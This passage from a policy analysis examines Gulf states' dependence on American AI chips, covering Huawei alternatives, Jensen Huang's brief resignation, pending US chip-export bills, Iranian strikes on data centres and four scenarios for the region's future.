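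Chinese chips are not yet good enough to replace American ones. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips did more computing than Nvidia's 72-chip rack but used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. This matters less in the Gulf than almost anywhere else because gas and solar power there are cheap, but a hall with 100 megawatts of power would still hold less than half as much computing if Huawei supplied the chips. Huawei has scheduled better Ascend chips for late 2027 and late 2028. It is unclear whether it can make enough of them to export, and a Gulf buyer would still have to consider the American penalties for using them.

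Chinese open-weight models could make a switch to Huawei chips easier. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, Huawei had software ready to run it on Ascend chips the same day. A Saudi company that mainly runs models like this for its customers could switch with modest effort, while an Abu Dhabi laboratory that trains its own models on Nvidia chips would find it much harder. Humain's use of MiniMax therefore gives it the option of leaving Nvidia later, though it doesn't weaken their ties now.

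### Eleven days without Jensen Huang

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, a small test of the Gulf's dependence on one man. Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO's resignation mean for the Middle East's AI buildout?* (2026) warned that the fallout could hurt the region's technology plans at a crucial moment. A week later, *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game* (Cabral, 2026) reported that analysts thought he was unlikely to return and that AI diplomacy might become tricky without him.

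Hancock asked two specialists what the Gulf should expect. Mohammed Soliman thought the existing deals were safe but expected the relationship to lose momentum without Huang. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that Huang had his own relationships with Gulf leaders, which a successor could not quickly replace. Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, focus more on compliance and make fewer "splashy announcements".

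The board then unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November. Trump had publicly called for this the day before (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). Vice President Vance helped the board get assurances that the administration didn't consider Huang a security threat and that he didn't face criminal charges (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure*, 2026).

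On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The halt did not cover the Gulf states, and no public report shows that any Gulf customer lost or postponed an order. A month earlier, Humain had announced that its latest project with Nvidia would start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027.

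Gulf cloud companies may notice a new Nvidia requirement more. On 30 November Nvidia said that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence program, which can track the chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the company will apply the new American remote-access rules worldwide. Nvidia did not name Core42 or Humain, but both rent out computing power, so the requirement could well cover them.

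Winter-Levy was therefore right about compliance, although he had assumed Huang would be gone. New rules and investigations seem to have mattered more to Nvidia's conduct than who was running it. Eleven days is too short to say much about Huang's value as a salesman, because large chip orders take months to arrange. The affair is better evidence of how Trump works, since he stepped in personally to restore the head of a private company. That approach would be familiar to Gulf rulers who prefer to settle business with one powerful man.

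### Three bills and the defence package

Congress may soon write some of the terms of Gulf access into law, which would make them less dependent on any president. Three chip bills are close to being added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Lawmakers moved to include them in July, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

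The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Its section on Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres could write part of BIS's November rule into law. Without a statute, a later administration could drop that rule. The bill would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other sales of advanced chips. An earlier House version applied that review to China and other adversaries. If the final text covered more countries, each big Saudi order could become a fight in Congress.

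The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf most directly, through its location or inventory checks. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. It would affect Gulf buyers indirectly if it slowed Huawei's production, because Gulf governments would then wait longer for a real alternative to Nvidia.

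On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them to the defense bill, and Bloomberg expected the text of the package within days, as Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

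Both chambers still have to pass the package and Trump has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the bills have a good chance if they stay in the package. But last year Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed. Any bill that hasn't become law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced.

### What a deal with China would do to the Gulf

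Gulf governments also have to watch what Trump offers Beijing. He visited China in May 2026 and received Xi Jinping in Washington in September, when Senate Democrats publicly pressed him over his dealings with Xi and the debate over chip controls intensified, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). BIS still restricted remote access two months after the September meeting.

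If Trump let China buy Blackwell chips as part of a trade deal, Chinese companies would have less reason to rent or smuggle them, and Washington would have less reason to police data centres in Riyadh. Gulf buyers would also lose the advantage of getting chips that China can't buy, and would have to compete for supply with some of the richest technology companies in the world. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily prevent Trump from making this offer. If its ban started at the end of 2026, it would last until at least the middle of 2028.

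### The war and American protection

The war with Iran made the Gulf states more dependent on the United States but also reduced their trust in it. American systems helped stop most of the drones and missiles, but the war had caused those attacks, and data centres proved easy to hit. After the strikes in early March, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a strike near one in Bahrain had damaged equipment there. It advised customers to move their workloads to other regions.

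Cloud companies normally divide a region into separate zones, so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. Amazon has three zones in the UAE, and the attacks impaired two of them. A bank with a backup in a second zone could therefore have lost both copies of its service at once. The obvious remedy is a backup in another country, but Gulf governments want to keep sensitive data at home.

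Data centres run by a Chinese company would not clearly be safer, since the war also disrupted ports and industrial parks with Chinese involvement, and China doesn't offer air defence. The damage gives Gulf rulers a reason to ask for more interceptors, spread out their data centres and sign pacts with countries such as Pakistan and Turkey, but little reason to replace Microsoft with Alibaba. It could make American companies more hesitant to invest in the Gulf, especially if insurers refuse to cover acts of war.

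### Four ways it could go

| Scenario | What would happen | Events that would signal it |
|---|---|---|
| American systems spread | G42 becomes mostly American-owned, and Saudi Arabia gets its own list of exempt buyers | A G42 share sale before its exemption expires on 6 April 2027; a BIS rule for Saudi Arabia; Humain's large deployments starting in mid-2027 |
| Access continues on tighter terms | Gulf buyers get chips but accept tracking, closer customer checks and slower licences | Congress passing the three bills by 3 January 2027; BIS refusing licences for large Chinese rentals after the 17 February 2027 deadline |
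| Washington reverses course | Congress or a new president cancels the Emirati exemptions | Hearings on World Liberty and MGX; the presidential election on 7 November 2028; a new president on 20 January 2029 |
| The Gulf returns to hedging | Operators buy Chinese chips in bulk, as a reserve or a replacement | Huawei exporting its late-2027 chips in large numbers; a Gulf order for tens of thousands of them; Washington failing to respond to a major Iranian attack |

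Tighter terms look most likely up to 2028. Nvidia and BIS have already begun to impose them, Republicans and Democrats both support the bills, and Gulf buyers have no better supplier. Expansion could also speed up, particularly in the UAE, because it would suit nearly everyone in Washington for G42 to be American-owned and to report where its chips are.

A reversal would probably be selective. A new president could easily withdraw the promise to MGX, and perhaps G42's privileges, but would have less reason to stop Microsoft or Oracle from supplying their own data centres. Even a selective reversal could push the Gulf states back towards hedging, whoever ruled them.
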